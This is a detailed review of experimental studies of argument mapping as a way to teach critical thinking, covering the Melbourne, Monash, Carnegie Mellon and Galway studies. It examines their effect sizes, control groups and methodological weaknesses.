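# Independent experimental studies of argument mapping: Carnegie Mellon, Galway, Princeton and later tests

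## Argument maps and the evidence before the independent tests

An argument map is a diagram of a piece of reasoning. Each claim sits in its own box, and lines show which claims support or oppose which. Argument maps are also called argument diagrams or argument visualizations. According to van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, the method has nineteenth-century roots but became popular only when software made the maps faster to draw and redraw. Teachers use it mostly in critical thinking courses, where students learn to find the argument in a text, lay out its parts and judge it.

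Tim van Gelder developed an argument mapping course and its software at the University of Melbourne, and the group there produced the strongest early evidence that maps improve reasoning. The Melbourne students improved a great deal, but it was much harder to tell whether the maps caused the improvement. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, in Galway and at Princeton later ran their own tests.

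### One argument, three layouts

Maralee Harrell, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon whose own experiments began in 2004, illustrates the idea with a short argument about climate, which in prose runs roughly like this. Life is worth protecting, as everyone would agree, and the environment keeps all of us alive, so we need to protect the environment. Greenhouse gas emissions threaten it, because the gases trap the sun's energy and heat the planet, which could be catastrophic for the environment. So we have to cut these emissions.

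Philosophers traditionally rewrite such a passage as a numbered list with the conclusion at the bottom:

1. Greenhouse gases trap solar energy.
2. Greenhouse gases heat the planet.
3. A hotter planet could be a catastrophe for the environment.
4. Greenhouse gases are a threat to the environment.
5. All life depends on the environment.
6. Life deserves protection.
7. We need to protect the environment.

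Conclusion: We have to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

The list removes the padding but puts the seven premises on one level. It doesn't show that only premises 4 and 7 directly support the conclusion, or that premise 1 serves only to support premise 2.

In a map, the conclusion goes in a box at the top. A single line joins it to two boxes side by side below, which contain the premises that greenhouse gases are a threat to the environment and that we need to protect the environment. These premises are linked, meaning they support the conclusion only together. If nobody needed to protect the environment, a threat to it would be no reason to do anything. Below them, premises 5 and 6, another linked pair, support the claim that we need to protect the environment. Premises 2 and 3 support the claim about the threat, and premise 1 is at the bottom, under premise 2.

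An independent premise gets its own line to the conclusion. If the writer had added that cutting emissions would also clean the air in cities, that claim would be independent, because it would still support the conclusion even if the premises about the climate were false.

The difference matters when somebody objects. In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder work through a map in which an objection defeats one premise. The reason containing that premise fails, but a separate reason next to it is unaffected. Harrell's argument has no separate reason, so a good objection to premise 3 also brings down premise 4 and leaves the conclusion unsupported. Someone reading the numbered list might think the other six premises were unaffected.

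In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy describes teaching the Melbourne course and reports that students' most common mistake was to draw linked premises as independent ones. Given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", students would draw a separate line from each premise to "Socrates is mortal", as though each supported the conclusion without the other.

### The Melbourne results

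The main Melbourne study is *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004). Its participants were first-year students who took a twelve-week critical thinking course in 2002 or 2003 and worked through graded mapping exercises in a program called Reason!Able. They took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST), a 34-question multiple-choice test, in the first week and again after the course. About half started with one version and half with the other, then they swapped. Of the 292 students who enrolled, 232 completed both tests, and their mean score rose from 18.82 to 22.40.

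Researchers convert a rise of 3.58 questions into an effect size, d, to compare it with results on other tests. They divide the difference between two means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about 68 per cent of scores fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The CCTST manual gives a standard deviation of 4.46 for US college students, and 3.58 divided by 4.46 is 0.80. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to the 79th percentile. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same calculation works for two groups. If a mapping class has a final mean of 22 and a comparison class has one of 20, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.5.

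Twardy, a sceptic and inexperienced lecturer from Monash University, took over the Melbourne course for a semester and still recorded a gain of about 0.72. The course could therefore produce gains without van Gelder as lecturer, which makes it less likely that they came from an inventor's enthusiasm for his invention. Twardy did still have van Gelder's materials, software and help with the tutorials.

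By 2015 van Gelder had collected 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States, many of them unpublished. The pooled gain was about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Van Gelder compared these figures with gains of around 0.11 from a semester at university without any special teaching and about 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general. On that basis, mapping courses appear to produce roughly twice the gain of the usual critical thinking course.

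The pooled gains all come from students who learned mapping. Some are from published studies from Carnegie Mellon, Galway and Monash, but the 0.7 figure leaves out any comparison groups in those studies. The link between intensity and gain is also weaker evidence for maps than it looks, because the high-intensity courses had more homework and more expert instructors as well.

### What a gain in one class is made of

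The Melbourne students' gain of 0.80 between the two sittings of the test combines the effect of drawing maps with several other effects. By the second sitting, the students were a few months older and had spent a semester at university, which improves reasoning a little by itself (researchers call this maturation). They had already taken this kind of test once. They had also taken a course in critical thinking, with lectures, tutorials, homework and feedback, some of which would have helped even if they had drawn no maps. The size of each effect can't be worked out from the total.

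Van Gelder and colleagues tried to subtract the gain students would have made without the course. In 2004 they estimated that gain at about 0.3, based on earlier studies of first-year students, and credited the remaining 0.5 to their course. The 2015 chapter uses 0.11 instead, which would leave about 0.7. The estimated effect of the course therefore depends heavily on a figure taken from other students at other universities. It is also the effect of the whole course, not of the maps alone.

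The effect of practice at the test is harder to estimate. Swapping the two versions guards against one being easier, but not against familiarity. Twardy grants that students should do better the second time, and replies that this cannot explain why Melbourne students gained more than students elsewhere who also took the test twice. This makes a pure retest effect unlikely, but other differences between the classes could still explain the larger gain. For example, Melbourne took some of the strongest school-leavers in the country, and 5 per cent of its students' course mark depended on the better of their two test scores.

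The Melbourne software also logged how long each student worked, and hours of practice correlated with gain at 0.31. This is the best evidence in the 2004 paper that the exercises themselves had an effect. But students chose how much to practise, and keen students may both practise more and try harder in the final test.

These studies lacked a comparison group. Members of a no-instruction control group get no training in argument analysis but still mature and take the test twice, so comparing them with the mapping group shows whether the course as a whole works, but not whether the maps are the reason. Testing the maps themselves requires an active control group, which learns argument analysis by another method, such as listing premises or writing outlines, with similar amounts of teaching and practice. If the mapping group outperforms an active control group, it has probably gained something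 from the maps.

Randomly assigning students to groups makes it unlikely that the groups differ much at the start. When students choose their own class, or the comparison class comes from a different year, the study is a quasi-experiment, and the groups may differ in ability or motivation before the teaching starts. Researchers can adjust statistically only for differences they have measured, such as first test scores. As late as 2015, van Gelder wrote that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or an otherwise similar course without maps. Universities rarely let researchers assign students that way, and it is difficult to keep two versions of a course alike in everything else.

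### Monash and the 2006 review

Butchart, Forster and colleagues at Monash came closer to the right comparison in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (2009). They taught much the same twelve-week course in five successive semesters and changed the method each time. In their own mapping program, students highlighted part of a short text and clicked a button to label it as the conclusion, a premise or a co-premise (a linked premise), and a green tick or a red cross appeared at once. All students took the CCTST before and after the course.

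| Teaching method | Students | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Mapping in Reason!Able, no automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 |
| Peer Instruction | 40 | 0.40 |

The mapping class's gain of 0.45 is clearly more than zero, and more than twice that of the standard course. But the difference of 0.26 between the two can't reliably be attributed to the maps. The margins of error are 0.29 for the mapping class and 0.20 for the standard one, which gives the difference a margin of about 0.35, so it could be zero. Butchart and colleagues say that these comparisons permit no reliable inference.

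Two other rows of the table do not fit the Melbourne account well. Students who used Melbourne's own software gained hardly more than students with no maps. Peer Instruction, in which students vote on a question during the lecture, argue with a neighbour and vote again, did about as well as the best mapping class without any special mapping exercises. If the differences in the table are not just chance, they may come from quick feedback rather than from the diagrams. Butchart and colleagues suggest that their result fell short of Melbourne's 0.80 because their students spent five to seven hours on mapping, compared with about ten at Melbourne, and mostly worked alone, while the Melbourne students worked in groups.

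Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues had already published a wider check in 2006, *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, which examined whether the experiments on four programs were designed well enough to support their conclusions. They judged that the Reason!Able experiments were not, because they lacked a proper control group. One early Melbourne study did compare two classes, with 53 students using a forerunner of the program and 32 taking a traditional course. The mapping class improved significantly and the traditional class did not, but nobody had tested the difference between them, and a significant gain in one group but not in another can easily arise by chance.

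The other programs fared little better:

- **Questmap.** Law students chose for themselves whether to use the program or conventional methods. The 33 who used it scored somewhat higher in a practice exam than the 40 who did not (5.15 against 4.50), but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Convince Me.** Ten students who used the program came to hold beliefs that fitted their arguments better than those of ten who worked on paper. This result was significant, but the experimenters did not report whether they had assigned students at random.
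- **Belvedere.** Experimenters randomly assigned 60 students to set out a scientific problem as a graph, a table or plain text, and found no significant differences in what they learned. The table group did best and the text group worst, after only a brief session with the software.

Van den Braak and colleagues judged only the Belvedere comparison in their review to be internally valid, meaning that a difference in results could be attributed to the tool. That comparison found no significant difference, so the significant results in the review all came from weaker experiments. The reviewers still thought it reasonable to assume that the tools help, since most results leaned the same way. That seems generous, because a shared design flaw could also produce that pattern.

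Weak reporting extends beyond argument mapping and beyond that period. Schoute and Alexander (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, reviewed 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023 and found so much methodological detail missing that they questioned the studies' causal conclusions. The tests used in the studies also often did not match the researchers' own definitions of critical thinking.

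### A yardstick for later results

Philip Abrami and colleagues supplied the most useful general benchmark in a 2015 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that critical thinking instruction of all kinds had an average effect of 0.30 across 341 results from experiments and quasi-experiments. The average was 0.26 for undergraduates and 0.27 for teaching that lasted one semester. According to the summary, an effect of 0.30 means that a student who had the instruction has about a 60 per cent chance of outscoring one who did not.

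The meta-analysis also shows that effect sizes vary with study design. In the larger collection from which Abrami and colleagues started, single-group studies averaged 0.39, quasi-experiments 0.33 and randomized experiments 0.30. Van Gelder's 0.7 is a single-group figure, so 0.39 is the fairer comparison. His figure is still much higher, though the 0.39 covers schoolchildren as well as adults. When a mapping class outscores students who had no training in argument analysis, its lead should be compared with 0.30, because ordinary critical thinking teaching achieves about that much. An active control group should make a similar gain, so even a modest lead over such a group would be evidence for the maps.

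## Carnegie Mellon, 2004 to 2016: mapping in philosophy and writing courses

Harrell's largest study compared students who learned mapping with students who learned to analyse arguments in other ways, a comparison most of the Melbourne studies lacked. It ran in Carnegie Mellon's introductory philosophy course in 2004. The spring course had 139 students in four sections, one of which learned mapping, and the autumn course had 130 students in five sections, three of which learned mapping. Each section had its own lecturer and teaching assistant. Students chose their section, so the study is a quasi-experiment.

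The mapping sections began with two lectures on finding premises and conclusions and drawing how they connect. Students then did weekly homework, first on arguments of three or four sentences and by mid-semester on the course's philosophical texts. In the other sections, lecturers wrote arguments on the board as lists, and students paraphrased arguments from writers such as Plato and Descartes, picking out the premises and conclusions. Teaching assistants gave feedback on the homework in both groups. The listing sections were therefore an active control group, but a loose one, because their lecturers followed no set curriculum for argument analysis and Harrell does not report whether their students practised as much as the mapping students.

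### The test

The four spring lecturers wrote the test themselves. The autumn version contained five short arguments. One of them, from the post-test, runs: no physical object can travel faster than light, and a hydrogen atom is a physical object, so no hydrogen atom can travel faster than light. Students had to do five things with it:

1. State the conclusion (the claim about hydrogen atoms).
2. State the premises (the other two claims).
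3. Say whether the premises are separate reasons, work only in combination, or form a chain. Here they work only in combination.
4. Draw or outline the argument in any form they liked.
5. Say whether the argument is good or bad, and why.

Two coders marked each answer right or wrong, except for the drawing, which didn't count towards the score. For the last part, they accepted any explanation based on the truth of the claims or on how well the premises support the conclusion. A student would get the mark for writing that both premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, but not for merely agreeing with the conclusion. Where an answer was open to interpretation, Harrell averaged the two codes, so an answer the coders disagreed on earned half a mark. The autumn test was out of 20, and the spring test, which was slightly different, was out of 18.

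The coders agreed on 85 to 89 per cent of answers, but one coder in each pair was consistently stricter. Harrell's *Visualizing Arguments Improves Critical Thinking Skills*, an early manuscript on the study, reports 371 disagreements on the spring post-test, and the same coder was more lenient in 333 of them. This shouldn't bias the comparison, because both coders marked every test. They worked from anonymous copies in random order, but a neatly drawn map would have shown them that the student had probably learned mapping.

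Harrell had good reason to want written answers, because the CCTST doesn't ask students to take an argument apart. But the questions closely resembled the mapping sections' homework. The mapping sections' lectures had also covered the three relationships in the third part of each question, while the listing sections' lectures may not have. A lead on this test may therefore not carry over to reasoning in general.

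### The raw difference

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, mapping | 35 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Spring, listing | 104 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Autumn, mapping | 68 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Autumn, listing | 62 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Scores are fractions of full marks. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the scores shown. The last column gives the average gain as a share of the marks students had left to gain. For example, a student who goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has made half the possible gain.

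Both groups improved a good deal, and the mapping sections gained 0.04 more in each semester, which is less than one extra correct answer on the whole test. Pre-test scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 in the spring and 0.20 in the autumn, so the difference is a d of about 0.3 in the spring and 0.2 in the autumn. The gains varied so widely that each difference has a margin of error of about 0.06, so neither raw difference is statistically significant.

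### Why the adjusted difference is larger

Harrell's conclusion that mapping students gained significantly more is based on the adjusted difference, which accounts for pre-test scores. In the early manuscript's regressions, a student who started 0.10 higher than another tended to gain about 0.07 less. High scorers have less room to improve, and some of them did well on the pre-test partly by luck.

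The spring mapping students started 0.06 ahead of the listing students, so on this pattern they should have gained about 0.04 less. They actually gained 0.04 more, so the adjusted difference is about 0.08. The same calculation for the autumn gives about 0.07. Both differences are statistically significant, with effect sizes of roughly 0.6 in the spring and 0.3 in the autumn.

The raw difference shows which group improved more. The adjusted difference shows which group's student would finish higher if we compared one from each group with the same pre-test score. The two measures agree on average when students are randomly assigned, but they can differ when students choose their own section. Which measure is more accurate then depends on why one group started ahead.

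If the mapping students were lucky on the pre-test, their head start would have faded by the end of the semester, and the adjustment correctly allows for that. But if the mapping section attracted stronger students, much of their lead would have lasted without any maps, and the adjusted figure wrongly attributes part of it to mapping. The raw difference is also imperfect, because many students in the spring mapping section seem to have had little room left to improve. The section finished at 0.87, with scores much closer together than at the start. A reasonable estimate of the mapping sections' advantage is between the raw and adjusted figures, about 0.04 to 0.08 in both semesters.

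Two of the p-values in Harrell's 2012 article on the study are also wrong. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The article gives p-values below 0.001 for the share of possible gain in both semesters, but the F statistics printed beside them, 6.84 and 4.34, correspond to p-values of about 0.01 and 0.04. Both results are still significant, though the autumn result is only just below the 0.05 threshold.

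### Students who drew correct maps

Harrell also sorted students by how many correct maps they drew in the post-test, whichever section they had been in.

| Correct maps in post-test | Spring gain | Autumn gain | Spring share of possible gain | Autumn share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| One or two | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Three or more | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

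Students who drew at least three correct maps gained the most, and their lead over all other students was highly significant after controlling for pre-test scores. Students who drew the correct map for a question were also more likely to get all the other parts of that question right. Harrell took these results as strong confirmation that the ability to draw maps improves critical thinking.

These results can't show that drawing maps raised scores, because the maps and the scores come from the same test. To draw the hydrogen argument correctly, a student has to find the conclusion, find both premises and see that they work together. Those are the answers to the first three parts of the question. Anyone who understood the argument would tend to draw a correct map and score well, even if drawing the map didn't help. Able or hard-working students would also end up in the top group more often.

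Sorting students this way also makes the teaching look more effective than it was, because the mapping group then leaves out students who were taught mapping but never learned to draw a good map. The fairer test compares everyone whose section learned mapping with everyone whose section didn't. The mapping sections' raw lead in that comparison is 0.04.

### Method or lecturer?

In the spring, Lecturer 1 taught the only mapping section, so the data can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the lecturer. Lecturer 1 was probably Harrell, whose short account for the university's teaching centre, *Pre & Post Tests for Assessing the Effectiveness of an Argument Mapping Tool for Teaching*, describes comparing students taught with maps to sections taught without them.

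The early manuscript shows how much lecturers mattered. Adjusted for pre-test scores, the gains of Lecturer 1's students, who learned mapping, were 0.12 higher than those of Lecturer 4's students, who learned by listing. Lecturers 2 and 3 also taught by listing, and their students gained 0.07 and 0.08 more than Lecturer 4's. The difference between the best and worst listing sections (0.08) was therefore larger than the difference between the mapping section and the best listing section (0.04). The mapping section took the post-test in its final exam, while two of the three listing sections took it on the last day of class. This probably explains little, since Lecturer 4's section also took it in the exam and still gained the least.

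The autumn should have been more informative, because three lecturers taught mapping, but two lecturers' labels seem to be swapped in the manuscript. Lecturer 5 is listed as teaching mapping and Lecturer 4 as teaching listing. Lecturer 5's students gained 0.11 less than those of Lecturers 4 and 6, the reference sections, which as printed is a bad result for mapping. With these labels, the regression implies average gains of 0.18 for the mapping sections and 0.23 for the listing sections, but the published averages are 0.22 and 0.18. Swapping the two lecturers gives the published figures. The regressions also imply that Lecturer 5's students drew fewer correct maps than students in the reference sections, which would be odd for a mapping class.

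Even with the labels swapped, the results of the two methods overlap. Lecturer 2's listing students did about as well as the students of two of the three mapping lecturers. The mapping sections did better on average because Lecturer 1's students did particularly well and Lecturer 5's did particularly badly. With only nine sections and six lecturers, one strong class and one weak one can produce a difference of this size.

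Harrell's 2012 article reports that the lecturer made no significant difference to gains. The manuscript's regressions, on the same students, showed significant differences between lecturers in both semesters, and some of these remained after controlling for the number of correct maps. Harrell's accounts also differ on which students learned mapping. In *Using Argument Diagrams to Improve Critical Thinking Skills in 80-100 What Philosophy Is*, an early report on the same two semesters, Harrell mentions only Lecturer 1's students as having learned it. The later article adds two more sections in the autumn.

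### Whether students need software

The Melbourne group had taught mapping with its own program, but Harrell (2008) argued in *No Computer Program Required* that the program wasn't essential. Harrell concluded that the skill of mapping accounts for an important part of students' gains, no matter how they produce the maps.

The 2004 study can't test this properly, because lecturers and students used whatever tools they liked. According to Harrell's 2008 article, some lecturers used software and others a chalkboard or slides, while some students used drawing programs and others pencil and paper. The 2012 article says in one place that lecturers used slides or mapping software in class, and in another that they drew their examples by hand. In the account for the teaching centre, Harrell recalls giving students mapping software.

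The study did not compare students who used software with students who used paper, so it supports a weaker claim, that a course can teach mapping without requiring a particular program. Software may still help. Daily Nous' *An Accessible and User-Friendly Argument Mapping App* (2023), a guest post promoting one, cites a 2016 study by Eftekhari and colleagues in which courses with mapping software were more effective than courses with pencil and paper.

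### Two kinds of diagram in a writing course

Carnegie Mellon also requires first-year students to take a writing course, Interpretation and Argument. For years its teachers had used a different kind of diagram, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced in 1958. In *Using Argument Diagramming to Teach Critical Thinking in a First-Year Writing Course*, Harrell and Wetzel (2015) explain why they wanted to replace it.

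Toulmin gives each part of an argument a role. In the hydrogen example, the claim is that a hydrogen atom can't travel faster than light. The data are the facts offered in support, here that a hydrogen atom is a physical object. The warrant is the general rule that links the data to the claim, here that no physical object can travel faster than light. An argument may also have backing (a reason to accept the warrant), a qualifier such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which states when the data would not support the claim.

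The argument maps in the philosophy course follow a simpler model, which James Freeman developed from the work of Monroe Beardsley. It has only premises and conclusions, and a conclusion can serve as a premise for another conclusion higher in the map. The data and the warrant in the hydrogen example become two linked premises. If the writer leaves the warrant out, the student adds it as an implied premise.

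Harrell and Wetzel had two complaints about Toulmin's model. Students had trouble telling warrants from data, especially when the writer stated the warrant openly, and teachers had little time to sort this out in a course that also had to cover research and essay writing. The model also handles only one line of support at a time, so two independent reasons for a claim need two diagrams, and students can't see the whole argument at once. One advantage of the model is that it draws attention to what readers in a particular field will accept without argument. Harrell and Wetzel reported that students enjoyed discussing warrants but couldn't use the idea to revise their own writing.

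Their study covered 81 students over three semesters in 2009 and 2010. At the start and end of the course, each student read a text and wrote two essays, one analysing its argument and one evaluating it. Coders assessed features such as the number of different premises, explicit connections between premises and conclusion, and counterarguments. In the evaluation essays, they also looked for evidence behind each premise and for signposts that help readers follow the text.

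In the analysis essays, students who had learned mapping identified more of the relevant premises, explained the connections more explicitly and made fewer errors. In the evaluation essays, they improved more on six features, including evidence, counterarguments and signposting. Harrell (2015), in *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming*, adds that the effect remained after controlling for several other plausible explanations. The essays were a more demanding test than the one in the philosophy course because students had to write connected prose. But Harrell and Wetzel's chapter presents the results only as bar charts, without group sizes or standard deviations, so readers can't calculate an effect size. A higher count of these features also doesn't always mean a better essay, and a writing teacher may value some of them more than others.

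Harrell and Wetzel's study doesn't establish their conclusion that their maps are better than Toulmin's diagrams. Its stated hypothesis compares students who learned mapping with students who did not, and the charts label the second group only as having no argument diagramming. Some of those students may have learned Toulmin's model, since the course had used it for years, but Harrell and Wetzel don't report how many did or how thoroughly. The results suggest only that adding maps improved the course. Barstow, Fazio and colleagues (2016) observed in *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific Diagramming Tools on Writing* that most earlier work had still only compared diagramming with no diagramming, rather than one type of diagram with another.

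### A long and a short online course

Harrell also built an online mapping course with its own diagramming program, iLogos. Harrell estimates that the course takes two to four hours, and teachers usually set it as homework in the first week of class. After a few years Harrell released a longer version, with the same text but more numerous and varied exercises, and wanted to know whether writing them had been worthwhile.

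In *Teaching Argument Analysis and Representation with an Online Course*, Harrell compared the two versions among 136 students in the writing course in autumn 2011. Fifty-two took the long version and 84 took the short one. Before and after the course, each student answered ten questions drawn at random from a bank, and a computer marked the answers. Students who took the long version gained significantly more.

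Both groups learned mapping, so this result concerns the amount and variety of practice, not whether maps work better than lists or outlines. It fits the Melbourne finding that students who practised longer gained more. If Harrell had assigned the two versions at random, it would be stronger evidence than that correlation, but the poster on the study doesn't describe how students came to take one or the other. The test was also part of the same online course, so students who took the long version had more practice with the test's format as well as with arguments.

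## Galway, 2010 to 2015: experiments on recall and critical thinking

Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart, psychologists at the National University of Ireland, Galway, randomly assigned students to maps, text or outlines in most of their experiments, whereas Harrell's students had chosen their own sections. They began by testing whether students remember an argument better when they read it as a map, a more basic question than whether mapping improves reasoning.

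### Why a map might be easier to remember

Working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has room for only a few items. Someone reading an argument in prose has to remember a claim while looking for its supporting reason or an objection to it, which may be paragraphs away, and work out the argument's structure at the same time. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, argue that a map does some of this for the reader.

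A map places related claims close together and gives reasons and objections different colours. People tend to remember items better when they are grouped by position or appearance. Readers can also store a mapped argument both as a spatial pattern and in words, which psychologists call dual coding. Finally, the lines show the hierarchy, so readers don't have to work out which claim supports which and can put that effort into learning the content.

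If this explanation is right, map readers should both remember and understand more than text readers. Their advantage should be greater for longer arguments, which put more load on working memory, and it should last, because readers have stored the material in two forms. Maps should also beat hierarchical outlines. Part of Harrell's climate argument would look like this in an outline:

- We have to cut greenhouse gas emissions.
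  - Because greenhouse gases are a threat to the environment.
    - Because a hotter planet could be a catastrophe for the environment.
  - Because we need to protect the environment.
    - Because all life depends on the environment.

The outline shows the same hierarchy as a map, but without the boxes, arrows and colours. If maps work no better than outlines, those features probably add little.

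### Reading maps and reading text

In the first experiment, *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010), 400 undergraduates had ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. The argument was presented as a colour map, a black-and-white map or plain text, each with either 30 or 50 claims. Students who read maps remembered more than those who read text, but they didn't understand the argument any better. Black-and-white maps worked as well as coloured ones, so grouping by colour can't explain much of the advantage.

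The 2013 paper reports three more experiments, all with first-year students. Everyone first attended a 50-minute lecture introducing critical thinking and argument mapping, and took short tests of verbal and spatial reasoning. The researchers used the scores on these tests to adjust the results. Each question on the recall test was worth two points and gave a claim from the argument, followed by "Because" or "But" and blank lines. For the climate argument, a question might give "greenhouse gases are a threat to the environment" and "Because", and the student would supply the reason.

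In the first of these experiments, 131 students studied the 30-claim version of the computer argument for ten minutes. Some studied in a lecture hall and others alone in a booth, and within each setting the researchers randomly assigned them to a map or text. In the next experiment, 286 students spent 15 minutes studying a new argument, that aggression has biological causes. The researchers tested recall immediately and again a week later, when 199 students came back.

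| Argument and test | Maximum score | Text | Map | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, lecture hall | 28 | 5.80 | 7.97 | 0.5 |
| Computers, alone | 28 | 4.29 | 6.18 | 0.6 |
| Aggression, 30 claims, immediate | 24 | 7.76 | 10.83 | 0.8 |
| Aggression, 50 claims, immediate | 24 | 5.26 | 6.47 | 0.3 |
| Aggression, 30 claims, a week later | 24 | 6.28 | 7.58 | 0.3 |
| Aggression, 50 claims, a week later | 24 | 3.94 | 4.05 | 0.0 |

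Map readers did better on every immediate test, and their overall advantage was significant in both experiments. It held for two topics and two settings, which makes it the most consistent result from Galway. The advantage was usually about one more correct answer, and students in every group recalled less than half of what the test covered.

The test may also have favoured the maps. Arrows in this kind of map are labelled with words such as "because" and "but", and the test used the same words as prompts. Map readers had therefore practised with a format close to the test's, while text readers had to convert what they remembered into it. The introductory lecture could have helped too, since it taught students about maps and may have made them keener on that method. But the students had been reading text all their lives and were new to maps.

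The other predictions had less support. In the computer experiment, students also had to classify 12 claims as reasons for or objections to the idea that computers can think. Guessing would give an average of 6, and the four groups averaged between 6.54 and 7.44. Text readers scored slightly higher in both settings, but not significantly so. Ten minutes with a map didn't give students a good grasp of the argument, but this result doesn't show that maps are useless for comprehension, because scores so close to chance can't reveal much about who understood more.

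Longer arguments didn't increase the benefit of maps either. The map readers' immediate lead was 3.07 points for the short aggression argument and 1.21 for the long one, the reverse of what the researchers expected. After adjusting for reasoning ability, they found no significant difference between the two leads. Even so, if maps helped mainly by relieving an overloaded memory, one would expect a larger lead for the long argument.

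A week later the advantage was no longer significant. Map readers led by about 0.7 points, averaged over the short and long arguments, with a margin of error of about 1, so a small lasting benefit is possible. But among the students who returned, map readers' scores had fallen significantly further than text readers', although Dwyer and colleagues had predicted that map readers would forget less. The result for the long argument is especially uncertain because 47 per cent of its map readers missed the second test, compared with 31 per cent of its text readers and about 20 per cent of each short-argument group.

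### Filling in maps and outlines

The last experiment in the 2013 paper compared mapping with outlining. The researchers randomly assigned students to map, outline or summarise a 30-claim text about a US Supreme Court decision on the right to bear arms. Students read the text for five minutes and then worked on it for 20. The mapping group filled 12 empty boxes in a map with claims from the text, and the outlining group filled 12 blank lines in an outline. The summarising group took notes on a blank sheet, with instructions to concentrate on the last paragraph, which contained the 12 claims the other groups had to transfer.

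| Method | Students | Mean recall out of 24 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 48 | 9.42 | 3.77 |
| Outlining | 51 | 7.76 | 3.68 |
| Summarising | 37 | 4.84 | 3.25 |

Mapping (d = 1.30) and outlining (d = 0.84) both beat summarising by a wide margin. The comparison was uneven, however, because the mapping and outlining groups started with 18 of the 30 claims already in place, while the summarisers had to organise everything themselves.

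The researchers also excluded students who had transferred or written down fewer than four claims, judging that they hadn't made a genuine effort. Excluding students after random assignment can make the groups unequal, particularly if one task is easier to abandon than another. The summarising group was noticeably smaller than the others, possibly because it lost more students this way.

Dwyer and colleagues found no significant difference between mapping and outlining, and concluded that hierarchy may be the most important feature. That would explain why colour didn't matter in 2010. In the three later experiments, verbal reasoning scores were related to recall every time, but spatial reasoning scores only once. This is weak support for the idea that students were storing the map as a picture.

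Still, the experiment doesn't show that maps and outlines are equally good. The mapping group's lead of 1.66 points (a d of about 0.45) would just reach statistical significance on the raw scores, but adjusting for reasoning ability reduced it. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011), the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, gives an F statistic for each method's lead over summarising. The two appear to be swapped, because the smaller lead has the larger F. With that corrected, they imply that mapping led outlining by about one point after adjustment (a d of about 0.3). The boxes and arrows may therefore have had no effect or a moderate one, and a larger experiment would be needed to tell.

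### Twelve hours of mapping or outlining

The Galway group also ran a critical thinking course in two versions, one teaching mapping and the other outlining, because remembering an argument is different from judging it well. Dwyer had hoped for about 300 volunteers, but only 101 registered. Dwyer randomly assigned them to the two versions and recruited a no-instruction control group of 33 students who had wanted to take the course but couldn't fit it into their timetables. Of these 134 students, 81 took the final test.

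The course lasted six weeks, with two hours of class a week. The study took eight months, including a follow-up six months after the course. Students learned to analyse arguments, evaluate them and draw conclusions, and spent about three-quarters of class time on exercises. Both versions used the same recorded commentary and differed only in whether the slides and handouts showed maps or outlines. Two facilitators each ran one mapping class and one outlining class. The groups were much more closely matched than in Harrell's study, where the listing sections had different lecturers and no set curriculum.

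Students took one version of the CCTST before the course and another afterwards. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

| Score | Mapping | Outlining | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, before | 48 | 44 | 41 |
| Total, after | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| Analysis, after | 67 | 72 | 58 |
| Evaluation, after | 45 | 41 | 34 |
| Inference, after | 47 | 46 | 43 |
| Inductive reasoning, after | 59 | 58 | 50 |
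| Deductive reasoning, after | 42 | 42 | 36 |

Mapping students started four percentage points ahead of outlining students and finished one point ahead, or about a third of a question. These results give no evidence that mapping was the better method. The two versions of the test weren't equally difficult, so the before-and-after changes don't measure improvement alone, but this affects both groups alike.

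The three groups' total scores didn't differ significantly either. The researchers' published chapter, *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), reports that mapping students beat the controls on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and that outlining students beat the controls on analysis and inductive reasoning. In the thesis, the lead on evaluation is significant only when the mapping and outlining students are combined. These results overlap, because each CCTST question counts towards two of the five skills. Dwyer also didn't assign the control students at random.

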